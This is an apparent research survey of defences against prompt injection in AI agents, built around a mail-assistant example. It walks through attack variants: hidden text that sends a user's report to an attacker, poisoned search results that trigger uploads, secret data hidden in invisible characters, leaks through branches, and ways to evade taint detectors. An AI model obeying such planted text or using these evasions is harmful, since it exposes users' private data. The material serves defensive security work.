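Some installed apps may contain language models. `FindFileName`, for instance, probably needs one to work out which report Alice wants. That model receives the stranger's hidden text along with the rest of the mail, but it can only return a string.

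The extra message in variant A is therefore impossible, because the program is fixed before the hidden text arrives and contains only one `SendEmail` call. The text can still make `FindFileName` return the wrong file. This protection depends on the plan having no loop around `SendEmail`. If the user had asked the assistant to send the report to everyone who requested it, the plan would need such a loop, and a stranger could get a copy by asking for one.

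Variant B works against this plan. `FindAddress` returns the attacker's address, which is a valid string. The lattice check also passes, because clearance is given to the mail app, not to the recipient, so an app that may send the report to Alice may send it to anyone.

Replacing the secrecy labels with "trusted" and "untrusted" would not solve the problem. ACE combines the labels of everything an app receives, so to require a trusted recipient, it would also have to reject any request in which untrusted mail influenced the choice of attachment.

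A better plan takes the address from somewhere else:

```
address = LookUpContact(name="Alice")
```

The false notice then has no effect on where the report goes. But ACE does not require its planning model to write this line, and a model asked to read the mail might reasonably plan to take the address from it. The 2025 version also has a `UserInput` function, which a plan could use to ask the user for the address. The file name still has to come from the mail, so an attacker could cause Alice to receive the wrong file.

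*PlanGuard* (2026), which describes another system with an isolated planner, concedes the same weakness for requests such as "Pay the bill in the email".

### ACE's test results

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an app's output contains instructions to use one of 52 attacker apps. ACE called none of them in 1,054 cases, whichever models it used. On ASB, it called an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 runs. In each case the app suited the request, as when ACE chose one called MarketAnalysisTool to answer a question about investing. Li and colleagues do not count these as violations, because the planted text did not affect ACE's choice. However, ACE could choose a real malicious app in the same way.

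ACE's perfect score on InjecAgent follows almost directly from its design, because ACE fixes the plan before it reads the planted text. The score is useful evidence that the implementation has no obvious gap. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's app runs, so it would not count an attack that only changed an address. For comparison, a small model trained with StruQ followed the planted instructions in 7% of cases.

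ACE selected the right app and ran it without error in 85.3% of InjecAgent cases when GPT-4o wrote the plan and o3-mini did the matching. The rate was about 60% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5 did both jobs. The benchmark uses simple simulated apps and does not check whether the final answer is correct.

Tests from LangChain, a framework for building agents, do check the answer. One has the agent type words with a single tool, another has it type them with 26 tools, one for each letter, and the third has it answer questions from a small database with 17 tools. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct final result and the average time and model cost per request.

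| Models | One typing tool | 26 typing tools | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%, 10.8 s, $0.01 | 80.0%, 20.0 s, $0.55 | 81.0%, 15.7 s, $0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.0%, 11.7 s, $0.01 | 80.0%, 21.0 s, $0.27 | 85.7%, 14.7 s, $0.10 |
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | 100%, 20.1 s, $0.01 | 80.0%, 48.0 s, $0.49 | 66.7%, 28.2 s, $0.11 |

The test with 26 tools takes the longest because ACE may have to compare every abstract app with every installed one. ACE was still faster than IsolateGPT, whose developers reported 39 seconds with one typing tool and 127 seconds with 13. Those figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The published results do not include scores for an unprotected agent on these tasks, so it is hard to tell how much utility ACE loses.

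Some failures occur because the planner has no information about which apps are available. When one user wrote "Find my future flight", the planner made up an app that searches for upcoming flights, but the installed app looked up existing reservations. The matching model classified the two as incompatible, and the request failed. A planner with access to the list of installed apps would probably have interpreted the request correctly. ACE also handles only single requests so far, whereas people usually expect to be able to reply to an assistant.

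### Prompt Flow Integrity, which checks values as they cross

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes PFI, a system in which the agent plans one step at a time. Much like Willison's dual-model scheme, PFI splits the work between a trusted and an untrusted agent and uses placeholders such as `#DATA0` for untrusted text. The untrusted agent can have a few low-risk tools, such as web search, which it uses with a separate access token that grants fewer permissions.

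PFI adds two checks on what passes between the agents:

- **Data.** If the trusted agent puts a placeholder into a tool call that the untrusted agent has no permission to make, PFI alerts the user. The alert shows the actual value, where it came from and where it is about to go. Placeholders in the final answer also cause an alert.
- **Instructions.** Sometimes the trusted agent needs to follow directions in untrusted text, such as an installation guide. It has to ask for them explicitly, and PFI shows them to the user. If the user approves, the text enters the trusted agent's context.

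In the mail request, variant A fails because the trusted agent never receives the hidden text. In variant B, the trusted agent puts the placeholder for the attacker's address in the recipient field. Sending mail is a privileged action, so PFI stops and shows the user the full address. Unlike ACE, PFI checks whether each argument of a call is trusted, so it can flag the address specifically.

The alert may do little to help the user spot the fraud. PFI treats everything the untrusted agent read as a source of its answer. If that agent searched all of today's mail for the address, the alert will list all of today's mail as the source, without singling out the stranger's message. The user would get the same alert if the address were really Alice's. A user who chooses PFI's "Trust Always" option for the mailbox will no longer see such alerts.

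Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models on modified versions of AgentDojo and AgentBench OS, a set of command-line tasks. They added attacks that use false information or phishing links instead of instructions, so their results are more relevant to variant B than most other results. On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in 39–81% of tasks against unprotected agents, depending on the model, and in none against PFI.

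On AgentDojo, an unprotected agent completed 12.4% of tasks while resisting every attack, compared with about 10% for IsolateGPT and 61.9% for PFI. The figure was 40.2% for f-secure, an earlier system that also hides untrusted text behind placeholders but has no alerts. The unprotected agent completed 81.4% of tasks if attacks are ignored.

PFI's reported attack rate of zero is too favourable, because Kim and colleagues counted every alert as a blocked attack, reasoning that the user might refuse. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, few testers refused. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks about every tool call. That reduction is useful, but an assistant that handles dozens of requests a day would still interrupt its user dozens of times. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but their definition excludes alerts about harmless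 uses of an email.

On AgentDojo, PFI took 63% longer and cost 88% more than an unprotected agent. On the command-line tasks, it took more than three times as long. Kim and colleagues also examined 108 tasks that failed only when PFI was on. In about three quarters of them, the trusted agent had misused a placeholder or sent the untrusted agent a badly formed question. Newer models might do better, and Kim and colleagues suggest training models to work with placeholders.

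### When the next step is in the data

The main objection to fixing a plan in advance is that some requests do not contain enough information to write one. Suppose a user scans a letter and tells the assistant to "do what the attached letter asks". That could mean a payment, a signed form or a phone call, and ACE's planner has to write the program without knowing which.

ACE can handle some requests that look similar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of reading an email and adding it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. A plan can express this as a branch that depends on an app returning true or false. A stranger could still use the branch to put a false meeting in the calendar, but not to do anything else. The letter is harder because nobody can list the branches in advance. *APEX* (2026) says more generally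 that designs which isolate the planner cannot express a task whose plan really depends on what the agent reads.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people make such requests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers it very unlikely that untrusted data should determine which actions a mail and calendar assistant takes, or in what order. AgentDyn is built on nearly the opposite assumption, and every task in it requires replanning. *AutoDojo* has a category for requests that leave the choice of action to outside content, such as "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list". It found that defences work less well the more a request leaves open.

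*ActGuard* (2026) proposes planning less far ahead. At each step, the model predicts which tools it might need next, before seeing the result of the current step. If it then tries to use an unexpected tool, ActGuard inspects the action more closely instead of blocking it automatically. This suits the letter better than a fixed plan does, but it gives up ACE's guarantee because the predictions depend on the task's history, which can already include an attacker's text.

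PFI can also attempt the letter task, by asking the user to approve the instructions in the letter. *Adaptive Evaluation* objects that this brings back approval fatigue and a human decision that an attacker can target. The paper says the deepest open problem in the area is determining which tasks of this kind can be secured.

### Restricting the agent to suit its task

*Design Patterns* answers the objection by giving up on the fully general assistant. It argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as they rely on current language models. It recommends that developers instead build agents for particular jobs and restrict each one so that untrusted input cannot trigger any harmful action once the agent has taken it in. In a post with the same title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison called this very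 realistic but admitted that the trade-off is not popular.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives some formal support for the principle. It includes a machine-checked proof that an agent can prevent injected leaks if its first read of untrusted data permanently removes its access to the tools an injection could use. The proof holds only under certain conditions, including a trusted planner.

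ACE follows the paper's plan-then-execute pattern, and its use of a program as the plan also makes it an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Two other patterns restrict the agent more:

- **Action selector.** The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot might show customers a link to their last order or send them to the password settings. Text planted in the order cannot influence the model, but this pattern is no use for answering mail.
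- **Map-reduce.** A separate model call reads each document and returns an answer too limited to contain an instruction. To send this month's invoices to the accounts department, for example, each call would read one file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself included, but it cannot affect the other files or change the recipient.

Limiting the answer works best when the limit is very tight. For programming agents, the paper suggests converting untrusted documentation into a list of functions with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether an attacker could do harm even within that limit by using a name such as `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which refers to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files.

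A developer could combine these patterns to handle the letter. A model without tools would read it and choose from a short list of actions, such as "file it", "add a deadline to the calendar" or "draft a reply". Each action would have its own fixed plan. A malicious letter could trigger only the actions on the list, so the developer should leave out payments, or at least require the user to approve them. The assistant would still be useful for dealing with post, but it would no longer do whatever a letter asks.

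Even drafting a reply carries some risk. In its case study of a mail assistant, *Design Patterns* describes a hidden instruction that makes the assistant search for extra private information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The plan and the recipient would both be what the user intended, and a careful user could read the draft without noticing anything wrong.

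## FIDES and NeuroTaint, which track tainted text through a model

An assistant would not need a fixed plan if the harness could track at every step which data came from strangers. The model could plan as it went along, and the harness would block only the calls that untrusted text had influenced. TaintDroid could track data this way in phone apps, but tracking is harder with a language model, which can reword a text until none of its phrases remain, or act on a text without copying any of it. An assistant with a memory can also store a text and use it days later.

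FIDES, a Microsoft system, treats everything the model writes as influenced by everything it has read. NeuroTaint instead uses logs of what the agent did to try to identify which text influenced which action.

### Explicit, implicit and delayed flows

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint and distinguishes three ways text from a source can affect a sink.

In an explicit flow, content from the source appears in the sink's arguments, possibly in different words. The paper's example uses GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that reads web pages and writes reports. Hidden text on a page tells the agent to reword a confidential patient note and include it in its memo. The finished memo gives the patient's type of cancer and treatment, but a search for copied phrases would find very little.

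In an implicit flow, the source changes what the agent does without its content appearing in the tool call. For example, an agent built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework normally passes its search results to a tool that runs code. In a poisoned search result, an attacker claims that a compliance rule requires the agent to submit all results to an outside address first, and the agent uploads them there. This flow is only partly implicit, because the upload address comes from the poisoned result. A false email about an office closure that leads an assistant to cancel a meeting would be a purer example.

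A delayed flow passes through stored memory or from one session to another. In the example, an agent using the memory software Mem0 saves a confidential forecast that a project will bring in $84.6 million. Three days later, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes the figure. Someone reading only the second session's log could not tell where the figure first came from. Delayed flows can be explicit or implicit, depending on how the agent uses the stored text.

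Both variants of the mail attack have an explicit flow, because the attacker's address travels from a message to the recipient field. Variant A also has an implicit flow, because the hidden text causes the extra call. If the assistant saved Alice's false address and used it a week later, the flow in variant B would be delayed as well as explicit.

### How FIDES combines labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, with T ≤ U. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. FIDES combines labels with the join operation (⊔) from Denning's lattice:

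T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A result is therefore untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and a text based on two documents may go only to people allowed to read both.

If the model's context consists of messages *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ, its output gets the label

*L*(output) = *L*(*m*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*m*ₙ)

Tool descriptions count too, but they are normally trusted and public. The rule covers both rewording and persuasion because it doesn't depend on which text the model actually used. A tool's result and anything the tool writes get the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read. An untrusted note therefore stays untrusted after it is saved, as long as the memory software preserves its label.

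Ordinary code can make two checks before a tool call. The integrity check lets a consequential action go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality check requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the data. Even if a stranger's text triggers a call, the second check limits where private data can go.

Like TaintDroid, these checks don't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choices. To prevent these leaks, FIDES would have to block almost every public action after the agent had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

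### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

In an ordinary agent, one email from a stranger would make the integrity check block every consequential action for the rest of the task.

FIDES avoids this with variables, an idea from Willison's dual-model scheme. When a tool returns data that would change the context's label, FIDES stores the data and gives the planner (the model that chooses the tool calls) a name such as `#read_emails_0`. It hides only the fields that would change the label, so the planner may see the time of an email but not its body. Each stored value keeps its own label, so a trusted call can have untrusted arguments.

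As in Willison's scheme, the planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model about its contents. FIDES gives the model's answer the combined label of the question and the data. The planner can also bring the contents into its own context, which then takes on their label. It usually has to do this when the next step depends on the contents.

Restricting the form of the answer makes this safer. If the planner needs to determine whether an email contains a meeting request, the software can force the quarantined model to answer true or false. FIDES records this restriction in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false answer but reject untrusted free text. The planner reads only that answer. If it is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

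### The mail request with labels

For "read today's mail and send Alice the report she asked for", a simplified FIDES run might look like this, with the integrity labels on the right:

```
mail    = read_emails(today)               U
file    = ask(mail, "Which report?")       T ⊔ U = U
address = ask(mail, "Alice's address?")    T ⊔ U = U
report  = read_file(file)                  T ⊔ U = U
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)  call T, arguments U
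```

The final call is trusted because the planner wrote it after seeing only the user's request and the names of variables.

In variant A, the planner does not receive the hidden text, so nothing prompts it to write the extra call. If it did bring the mail into its context and follow the hidden instruction, the call would be untrusted, and the attacker would not be a permitted reader of the tax return. Both checks would fail, and FIDES would block the call.

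The outcome of variant B depends on the policy for `send_email`. In their tests, Costa and colleagues allowed a message if it passed the confidentiality check or if the call itself was trusted, regardless of its arguments. The call here is trusted, so FIDES would send the report to the attacker. The policy treats sharing as intentional if the planner chose it in a trusted context, even though the user here intended to share the report with Alice.

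Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that would stop variant B. It requires the call and the recipient to be trusted but allows untrusted message content. The attacker's address has the label U, so FIDES would block the call. An address from the user's contacts would have the label T and could receive the report, even though the file name came from the mail. ACE cannot make this distinction because it combines the labels.

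The confidentiality labels show why the tested policy was so permissive. Suppose only the sender and recipients of an email may read it. Combining Alice's message with the stranger's gives

{user, Alice} ∩ {user, stranger} = {user}

The file name came from a search of both messages, so the report now has the label {user} too. A strict confidentiality check would stop the assistant from sending it even to Alice. The planner could avoid this by searching only Alice's message, if it could trust the sender field. Mail servers can authenticate senders, as Costa and colleagues point out, but software still has to match the authenticated address to the right Alice.

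### Attacks stopped and tasks lost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no defence. With FIDES's variables but no policy checks, 21 still succeeded because the planner could read a variable and follow the instructions in it. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers excluded them after inspecting the runs, which left none. Some of the exclusions across their tests were calls that the policy had blocked but the benchmark had counted as successes.

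The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The owner of a real assistant has to label data without knowing where an attack will appear. FIDES also doesn't stop attacks that only change what the assistant tells its user, such as planted text that gets it to praise a hotel, though it can mark such text as untrusted when it displays it.

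The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs. OpenAI's o1 was a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, labels and checks but no variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
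| o1, no defence | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, labels and checks but no variables | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Hiding text in variables recovers some of the utility lost to the checks, and o1 used the variables better than GPT-4o did. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with o1 completed 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, but they measured this without the policy checks. With the checks on, FIDES is about 23 percentage points behind on a simple average of the four columns.

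Many of the tasks failed because FIDES worked as intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the instructions are untrusted. The researchers classified about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads. The tested version did not use restricted answers such as true or false, so the results don't show how many of these tasks could succeed with them.

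Other failures came from poor planning. In one Slack task, the planner listed all the channels even though the user had named the one to use, and the untrusted list tainted its context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes PRUDENTIA, a planner that receives the policies and the current label of its context so it can avoid such calls. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, or accept it as trusted. For private data, it asks about each tool call separately because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation.

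FIDES can also fail when data that an outsider can influence is labelled trusted. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner saw the amounts and dates, which the researchers had labelled trusted, but not the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, but anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger could influence the decision.

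### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

NeuroTaint uses the agent's log of prompts, tool calls, results, memory operations and recorded reasoning. Someone first specifies which tools are sources and which are sinks. The system then works as follows:

1. It builds a provenance graph, a map of where data came from and where it went. Each node is a tool call, and the connections carry taint labels. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the label with it and restores the label when the agent retrieves the text, even in a later session.
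2. For each sink, it collects every source that could have reached it through the graph and looks for the source's content in the sink's arguments. It begins with a unique marker added to the source text and then looks for overlapping wording.
3. If the wording doesn't match, it compares meaning. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and NeuroTaint measures how similar the two lists are. The usual threshold is 0.60. It also compares long documents piece by piece, since one malicious sentence has little effect on the score of a whole page.
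4. If it still finds no match, it tests for an implicit flow. It replaces the source with a neutral result such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action.

In the last step, a model makes a prediction and estimates its own confidence in it. Running the agent again without the source would be a more direct test, but it would take several repetitions because an agent's behavior varies from run to run.

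In the mail request, NeuroTaint should detect both variants because the attacker's address appears in a message and in the `send_email` call. It would also detect a flow if Alice had really changed her address, and quite possibly if her email had only named the report. These detections would be correct, since the user wanted her email to influence the call, but someone would still have to decide whether the flow was acceptable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, similarly notes that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it.

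### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench because they knew of no benchmark that labelled flows from source to sink. It contains 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence the sink. The other half includes 140 in which the agent uses a source and a sink with no flow between them, and 14 in which the source and the output only share a topic. The main test used gpt-4.1-mini as the agent's model and ran each scenario five times. A flow counted as found if the detector reported one in most of the runs.

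Precision (*P*) is the share of reported flows that are real, and recall (*R*) is the share of real flows that the detector reports. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Measure | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Implicit flows found | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Flows between sessions or agents found | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
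| False alarms in 200 scenarios without a flow | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. In ten of them, the agent had reworded the text repeatedly or recalled it from memory, until little of the original signal remained. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per step it examined, but the user would not have to wait for it because it ran after the agent had finished.

### Is the comparison fair to FIDES?

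The researchers who built NeuroTaint also wrote TaintBench's scenarios and labels, and the benchmark tests the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find. However, two of them reviewed every scenario template, and they finalized the labels before comparing the detectors. On benchmarks made by other researchers, NeuroTaint and FIDES performed almost identically. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu, another benchmark of risky tool use. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than data flows, so they don't show which system tracks data better.

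FIDES was built to block unsafe flows, and it deliberately overestimates taint to avoid missing any. This design should produce a high false-alarm rate on TaintBench, but it doesn't explain why FIDES missed 92 of 200 flows. Half the scenarios contain a flow, so a detector that flagged every scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, compared with the 0.522 reported for FIDES. FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it should behave more like that detector, because it treats everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as tainted.

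The published score is weak evidence about FIDES as Microsoft designed it, because the version in the comparison seems to have been much simpler. Cai and colleagues describe it as looking mainly for known paths between source and sink tools. It flagged none of the 80 scenarios in four of the frameworks, which suggests it didn't recognise those frameworks' tools. Those scenarios account for 40 of its 92 misses, and without them its F1 would be about 0.58. It also missed 6 of the 15 scenarios in which an exact marker from the source appeared in the sink.

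NeuroTaint's own score also needs caution. Cai and colleagues mention that "safe-control policies" used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95. If these policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, the detector's settings depended on the correct answer, which would reduce its false alarms. Even so, it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and output only shared a topic. This is worrying for a mail assistant, because a reply usually shares a topic with many other messages in the mailbox.

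When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 and its F1 to 0.678. Cai and colleagues attribute this to stronger models refusing suspicious actions. The labels describe what should happen in a scenario, so an attack that the model resisted counts as a flow the detector missed. The lower score may therefore reflect a safer agent rather than a worse detector, but the published figures don't separate the two.

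### A guarantee or an estimate

FIDES can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. If the mail body is labelled untrusted and the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, nothing written in the mail can make its body count as one. The guarantee depends on correct labels, a suitable policy and software that enforces both. FIDES must also refuse some legitimate requests, because it cannot distinguish harmless influence by untrusted text from harmful influence.

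NeuroTaint is more selective, but attackers can try to evade it. They could reword a text until it scores below the threshold. They could also put the same false claim in two emails. To test for implicit flows, NeuroTaint removes one source at a time and has a model predict whether the agent would still make the same call. Removing either email alone might not change the call, so the test could clear both. The model also reads the original text, which could include instructions aimed at it. TaintBench provides little evidence about such attacks because its scenarios were fixed in advance.

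The timing matters even more for a personal assistant. If an audit shows how a confidential forecast got into a company's report, the company can delete the stored copy, but a user can't recall a tax return that has already been emailed to an attacker. NeuroTaint's check might be quick enough to run before a sensitive call, but the evaluation did not test using it to block calls.

Costa and colleagues point to a compromise from earlier work by Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and others. Software estimates which messages the model needs for its response, removes the rest and has the model write the response again. The new response carries only the labels of the messages that remain. If the estimate is wrong, the answer is usually worse, because the model wrote it without the removed text. The approach reduces overtainting, although untrusted text could still influence which messages the software keeps.

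Wang and colleagues list FIDES and NeuroTaint as not yet peer reviewed, along with Agent-Sentry, a newer system that checks calls before they run. They advise readers to give conclusions in this area less weight than those in better-established parts of the field.

### Agent-Sentry checks where each argument came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) estimates risk while the agent is running. It requires the agent to report a source for every argument of a tool call and to state whether it copied, derived or made up the value. A manipulated model could misreport this, so Agent-Sentry also searches the untrusted text for the value. The search exposes an address that the agent copied from an email and attributed to the user, but it would be less reliable for reworded text.

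Each action then goes through up to three checks:

1. A small statistical model, trained on records of earlier runs, compares the sequence of calls and the origins of the arguments with normal and malicious behaviour. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous calls, ordinary code checks sensitive values such as recipients and account numbers. It can allow values seen in earlier harmless runs if they came from a trusted source this time.
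3. A language model judges the remaining calls, using the user's request and short excerpts of the untrusted text.

Provenance can help where a list of approved addresses cannot. In one example, the user sometimes emails Lily White, and an attacker plants an instruction to email her while the user is deleting a calendar event. The list has to allow both the user's own emails to her and the attacker's, or block both. Agent-Sentry can block the attacker's email because the address came from untrusted text and the user hadn't asked to email anyone.

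On its researchers' own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. When the researchers trained it on that benchmark and tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. They attribute the weaker results partly to new patterns of tool use and partly to requests that take all their sensitive details from outside text. Many requests to a personal assistant do this, including the one to send Alice her report.

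Sequeira and Iqbal report better figures for those original tasks in their abstract, with 95.1% of harmless runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. These figures come from a rule-based version that they fitted to the same runs they tested it on. All the tests replayed recorded runs, so they show whether Agent-Sentry would have blocked a call, but not whether the agent could then have finished the task another way.

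Agent-Sentry is also meant for agents with a specific job, whose normal behaviour is easier to learn than a general personal assistant's. A system trained on past runs may flag a user's unusual but legitimate request as an attack.

Variant B could well get past all three checks. The first would probably classify the call as ambiguous because the recipient came from untrusted mail. The second would pass it on because the address is new. The third, the judging model, looks for commands or claims of authority in the untrusted text, and a plain notice that Alice has changed her address may contain neither. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge this weakness, giving the example of a fake invoice that matches a real one except for the account number.

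## GAAP, which controls where each private item may go

FIDES and Agent-Sentry depend on knowing which data came from strangers. GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) treats everything the agent reads as possibly hostile and controls only what the agent sends out. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a layer of software between the agent and the services it uses. The user decides which outside parties may receive each private item. For example, a user might let an airline, and nobody else, have their passport number. GAAP stores these decisions and applies them to every later tool call, including calls in other tasks.

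### What GAAP assumes about attackers

GAAP trusts no language model, whereas most defences trust at least one, as long as it hasn't read anything malicious. Stanley and colleagues assume an attacker who can read all of the model's input, choose all of its output, and run some or all of the outside services. This covers a model that has followed planted text, makes mistakes, or was tampered with during training, as well as a dishonest company running the model. The conversation so far may also contain an attacker's instructions.

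GAAP is meant to guarantee that such an attacker learns no private data except what the user has allowed it to receive. GAAP treats the model's provider as an outside party like any other, so it needs the user's permission before it shows the model an email. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems that let users set permissions for agents, and only GAAP treated the provider as a possible adversary.

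The user still has to trust GAAP itself, which is about 6,200 lines of Python and normally runs on the user's own computer. Michael and Roesner found no formal verification of the code that enforces permissions in any of the 21 systems, though they thought GAAP might come closest.

GAAP guarantees only confidentiality. An attacker can still make the agent do the wrong thing, as long as no private data reaches a party the user hasn't approved. The attacker also learns when the user sends prompts and what they contain.

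### The private-data store

GAAP keeps the user's personal details in a database. Each entry has a name, such as "date of birth", and a value. The model receives only the names. When the agent needs a value, GAAP looks it up and labels it with its name, so the model can't mislabel a social security number as a phone number to get it past a permission check.

If the database lacks an item, the agent can request a new entry. GAAP shows the user the proposed name and prompts them for the value. The user can refuse, for instance because the name itself would reveal something private. An optional tool can search the user's files for the value, but the user must confirm the value it finds and allow the model's provider to see the matching files.

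GAAP treats prompts as public, so the database doesn't protect what users type into them. A user who wants to keep their age private should write "Given my age, am I eligible to vote?" and let GAAP look up the date of birth. That is a lot to ask of people who are used to typing an address or a medical symptom into a chat. The test requests in AgentDojo and AgentDyn also include private details.

Stanley and colleagues suggest adding software that removes private details from a prompt before the model receives it. The user would then have to trust that software to find them all. Alternatively, GAAP could label the whole prompt as private and ask the user before sending it, but it would then probably have to ask about many requests.

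### A plan in a small language

The model doesn't call tools directly. It writes a plan, and GAAP runs it. In the paper's running example, a user asks the agent to check them in for a flight. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
1  look up date_of_birth                            next: 2
2  look up passport_number                          next: 3
3  airline: check_in(birth=REF:1, passport=REF:2)   next: 4
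4  if REF:3 = "success"                             then 5, else 6
5  print "You are checked in."                      end
6  multishot_call("Check-in failed: REF:3")         new plan
```

`REF:1` stands for the result of line 1. Every line is either a tool call or an `if`, and a line can jump back to an earlier one to form a loop. The language has almost nothing else, so GAAP can fairly easily follow data through a plan. Tracking data through ordinary Python is much harder. Stanley and colleagues note that existing tools for this miss some flows, partly because their developers built them to find bugs rather than stop attackers.

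Line 6 lets the agent adapt, which ACE's fixed plans do not allow. `multishot_call` ends the current plan and gives the model the results it needs to write another. GAAP first checks that the user allows the model's provider to receive those results. Every call in the new plan then carries the labels of whatever private data the model received, because any of it could have influenced the plan.

A plan can also query a quarantined model about a piece of text and use the answer in later steps. The same permission check applies, and the answer inherits the text's labels.

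### Labels from data and from branches

Private data can enter a plan only from the database or from a tool's result. GAAP labels a file with its path, and any other tool result with a description of the call that produced it. Anything computed from labelled data gets the same labels.

The choices in a plan can also leak data, and FIDES does not prevent this. In one test attack, the attacker plants text instructing the agent to call one tool if the user has diabetes and a different tool if not. Neither call contains the diagnosis, but anyone who can see which tool ran learns it.

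To handle this, GAAP finds the point where the two branches of an `if` meet again. Every line on either branch before that point gets the labels of the data that the `if` tested. Both tool calls in the diabetes attack therefore count as disclosures of the diagnosis, and GAAP checks whether the user has permitted them. If the plan contains a loop, every line in the loop gets the labels.

Blocked calls could also leak data. If GAAP stopped the whole plan when it blocked a call, an outside service might detect that a later call never arrived. GAAP therefore returns an error for the blocked call and continues with the plan.

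That error needs a label too. Suppose a malicious plan tries to send the diagnosis to the attacker, but only if the user has diabetes. GAAP blocks the call. The plan then sends the attacker the message "hello" if it finds an error. If the error had no label, the message would appear to contain nothing private, yet its arrival would reveal the diagnosis. Because GAAP labels the error, the message inherits the label and also needs permission.

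Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian's design, is more open about refusals than GAAP. It tells the agent why it refused an action, and the agent can propose another. This helps an honest agent finish its task, but GAAP has to account for an agent that would use a refusal to pass on information.

Stanley and colleagues claim that GAAP prevents leaks through tool calls and through the absence of tool calls. They do not claim that it prevents leaks through timing, such as a delay while the user considers a question.

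### Permissions that last

Before each tool call, GAAP works out which private items could reach which outside parties. It looks up each combination in a permissions database, where every row contains an item, a party, and "allow" or "deny". If no row matches, GAAP pauses and asks the user, for example, whether an email address may receive the contents of a file. It saves the answer unless the user chooses to allow the disclosure just once.

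The database starts empty because people differ in what they want to share and with whom. Users can change or revoke a permission at any time. Of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, only six, including GAAP, clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them, and two of those six allowed changes only between sessions.

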